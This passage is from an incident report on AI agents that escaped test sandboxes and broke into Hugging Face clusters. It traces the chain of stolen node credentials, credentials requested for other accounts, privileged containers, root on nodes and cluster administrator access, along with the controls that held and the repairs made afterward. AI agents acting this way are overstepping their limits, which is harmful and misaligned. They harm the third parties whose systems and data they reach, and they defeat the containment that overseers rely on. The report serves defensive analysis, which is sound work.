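After that, the agents advanced mostly through permissions that Hugging Face had granted by mistake. The rule about remote addresses applied to datasets, but code running on a worker could contact the metadata service directly. The agents did this to get the credential of the node, the machine the worker ran on. They then used that credential to request credentials for other accounts in the cluster.

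One of those accounts, which belonged to storage software, could start new containers anywhere in the cluster. Hugging Face had no rule against privileged containers, so the agents started one that could reach its host's files. By 19:53 they had root on one node, and they later spread to eleven. The "restricted" Kubernetes standard would have blocked such a container.

The agents got their widest access from a credential for an internal service that connected staff and programs to the clusters. Hugging Face had given several clusters the same credential and, by mistake, put it in the group with full administrative rights. According to noze, the agents used it at 22:43 to become administrators of several clusters, about six and a half hours after the time OpenAI gives for the first command. Hatagale reports that they gained control of two of the clusters within one second of each other.

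OpenAI's account differs slightly. OpenAI says the credential was used around midnight and gave access equivalent to an administrator's, but that this access was used only to list what was there. Agents in other runs then started containers in two more clusters. OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours covers the whole spread from the first worker to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters.

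Both accounts support the main finding that one shared credential turned a local compromise into a company-wide one. Many of the agents' actions achieved nothing, and only 56 of the 17,600 that Hugging Face reconstructed moved data out.

### The agent that Kubernetes refused

One GPT-5.6 agent started from nearly the same place but gained much less access. It used the same flaw to run code on a different worker and obtained a node's temporary credential, which let it read information about that node and about the group of containers it was in. Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings of the cluster and for stored secrets.

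The agent had run hostile code in a production system and stolen a valid credential, but the credential gave it little access, which is what least privilege should ensure. The agents that got further had also started with a node's credential, but they used it to request credentials for other accounts, some of which had far more permissions. The limit on the node's credential therefore worked only against an agent that didn't find this method.

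The GPT-5.6 agent may have stopped because its model was less persistent, its run ended, or its node had no useful account. We can't tell which from one case. OpenAI is also the only source for the refusals.

The refusals also did not contain every GPT-5.6 agent. Another took a production credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset. It did not need to run code at Hugging Face or escalate its privileges, because other agents had already done both.

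### Limited damage, and slow alarms

The known harm to customers was small considering how much access the agents had. In the extracts Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the hacking benchmarks. They also read records related to searches of its dataset service. Public models and datasets were unaffected. Hugging Face itself lost more, including credentials for its cloud accounts and messaging system. OpenAI says agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

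Some controls worked. Hatagale reports that the cloud provider's permission system blocked every real change the agents attempted there. On 13 July, an agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never became part of the product.

The agents' aims also limited the damage. They wanted information about a benchmark, so they sent most of their potentially destructive cloud commands in a test mode that changes nothing. The small number of affected customers is therefore weak evidence of what someone who wanted to delete data could have done with administrative access to the clusters.

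Like OpenAI, Hugging Face had warnings. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-based system that connects separate signals with discovering the attack. According to Hatagale, the system connected them but failed to raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team. According to noze's summary, however, the signals were not connected during the attack. In either case, the agents did most of their work on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, before anyone stopped them.

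### Repairs at the entrance and repairs inside

OpenAI's repairs of early July mainly closed an entry point. After 20 July, it continued this work by reporting more flaws to JFrog and helping to test the fixes. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a commentary on Hugging Face's timeline of the same name, Willison (2026) counts eight flaws credited to OpenAI's staff in the release notes for a new version of Artifactory. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. These two steps reduce the number of attempts to cross a boundary without making any boundary stronger.

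Other repairs limit what agents can do after an entry point fails. OpenAI now requires a microVM for this kind of research workload, and at first it blocked all outgoing connections from these workloads. It placed separate network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster, and tried to ensure that a compromised service can't change either set. It also rebuilt the cluster the agents had taken over and blocked new public entrances to the network.

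The microVMs alone would not have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, because the agents reached the internet without leaving their virtual machine. The network controls address that route more directly.

OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the environment. This removed the risk from its undiscovered flaws as well as its known ones, and eliminated a shared cause of failure for many sandboxes. OpenAI reported that it was also isolating, restricting or replacing the services these workloads could still reach, so that none would offer a way around the other controls.

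Hugging Face closed the way in by fixing both flaws in its dataset processing. To limit the impact of the next flaw, it introduced stricter rules for which containers its clusters accept. It also blocked containers from reaching the metadata service, which according to noze it had not done before the incident. An attacker running code on a worker would now have to find other ways to become root on a node and to obtain its credential. Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

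Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the stolen credentials. That removes the current attacker, but a new credential with the same permissions is just as dangerous if stolen. Hatagale, whose employer SecureLayer7 sells security testing, recommends giving each cluster its own credential with only the permissions it needs. With that setup, the agents would have had to steal several credentials to get as far as they did with one.

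| Foothold | Entry point | Privileges gained | Control met | Impact | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test sandbox, 9 July | Permission to run code in the test | Root in the parent virtual machine | Network controls refused a direct connection; the package service provided a way round | Internet access, which other agents already had without this root access | OpenAI alone |
| OpenAI's package service, 19 July | Flaws in the service | Root on its host, then cluster administrator | None that stopped the spread before staff intervened | 956 secrets read; cluster rebuilt | OpenAI alone |
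| Modal customer's container, from 9 July | Public application that ran submitted code without a login | Root in the container | Modal's isolation held; outgoing connections remained open | Relay for attacks on others | OpenAI and Hugging Face; Modal for its isolation |
| Hugging Face workers, research-model agents, from 11 July | Data-processing flaws, the first of which disclosed credentials without running code | Root on nodes; administrator of several clusters | Cloud permissions refused changes; cluster permissions were too broad | Five customer datasets, internal credentials and source code | Both companies; OpenAI alone for the count of 41 workers |
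| Hugging Face worker, one GPT-5.6 agent | Same code-execution flaw | Credential of one node | Kubernetes refused wider listings and secrets | Limited information about one worker and its node | OpenAI alone |
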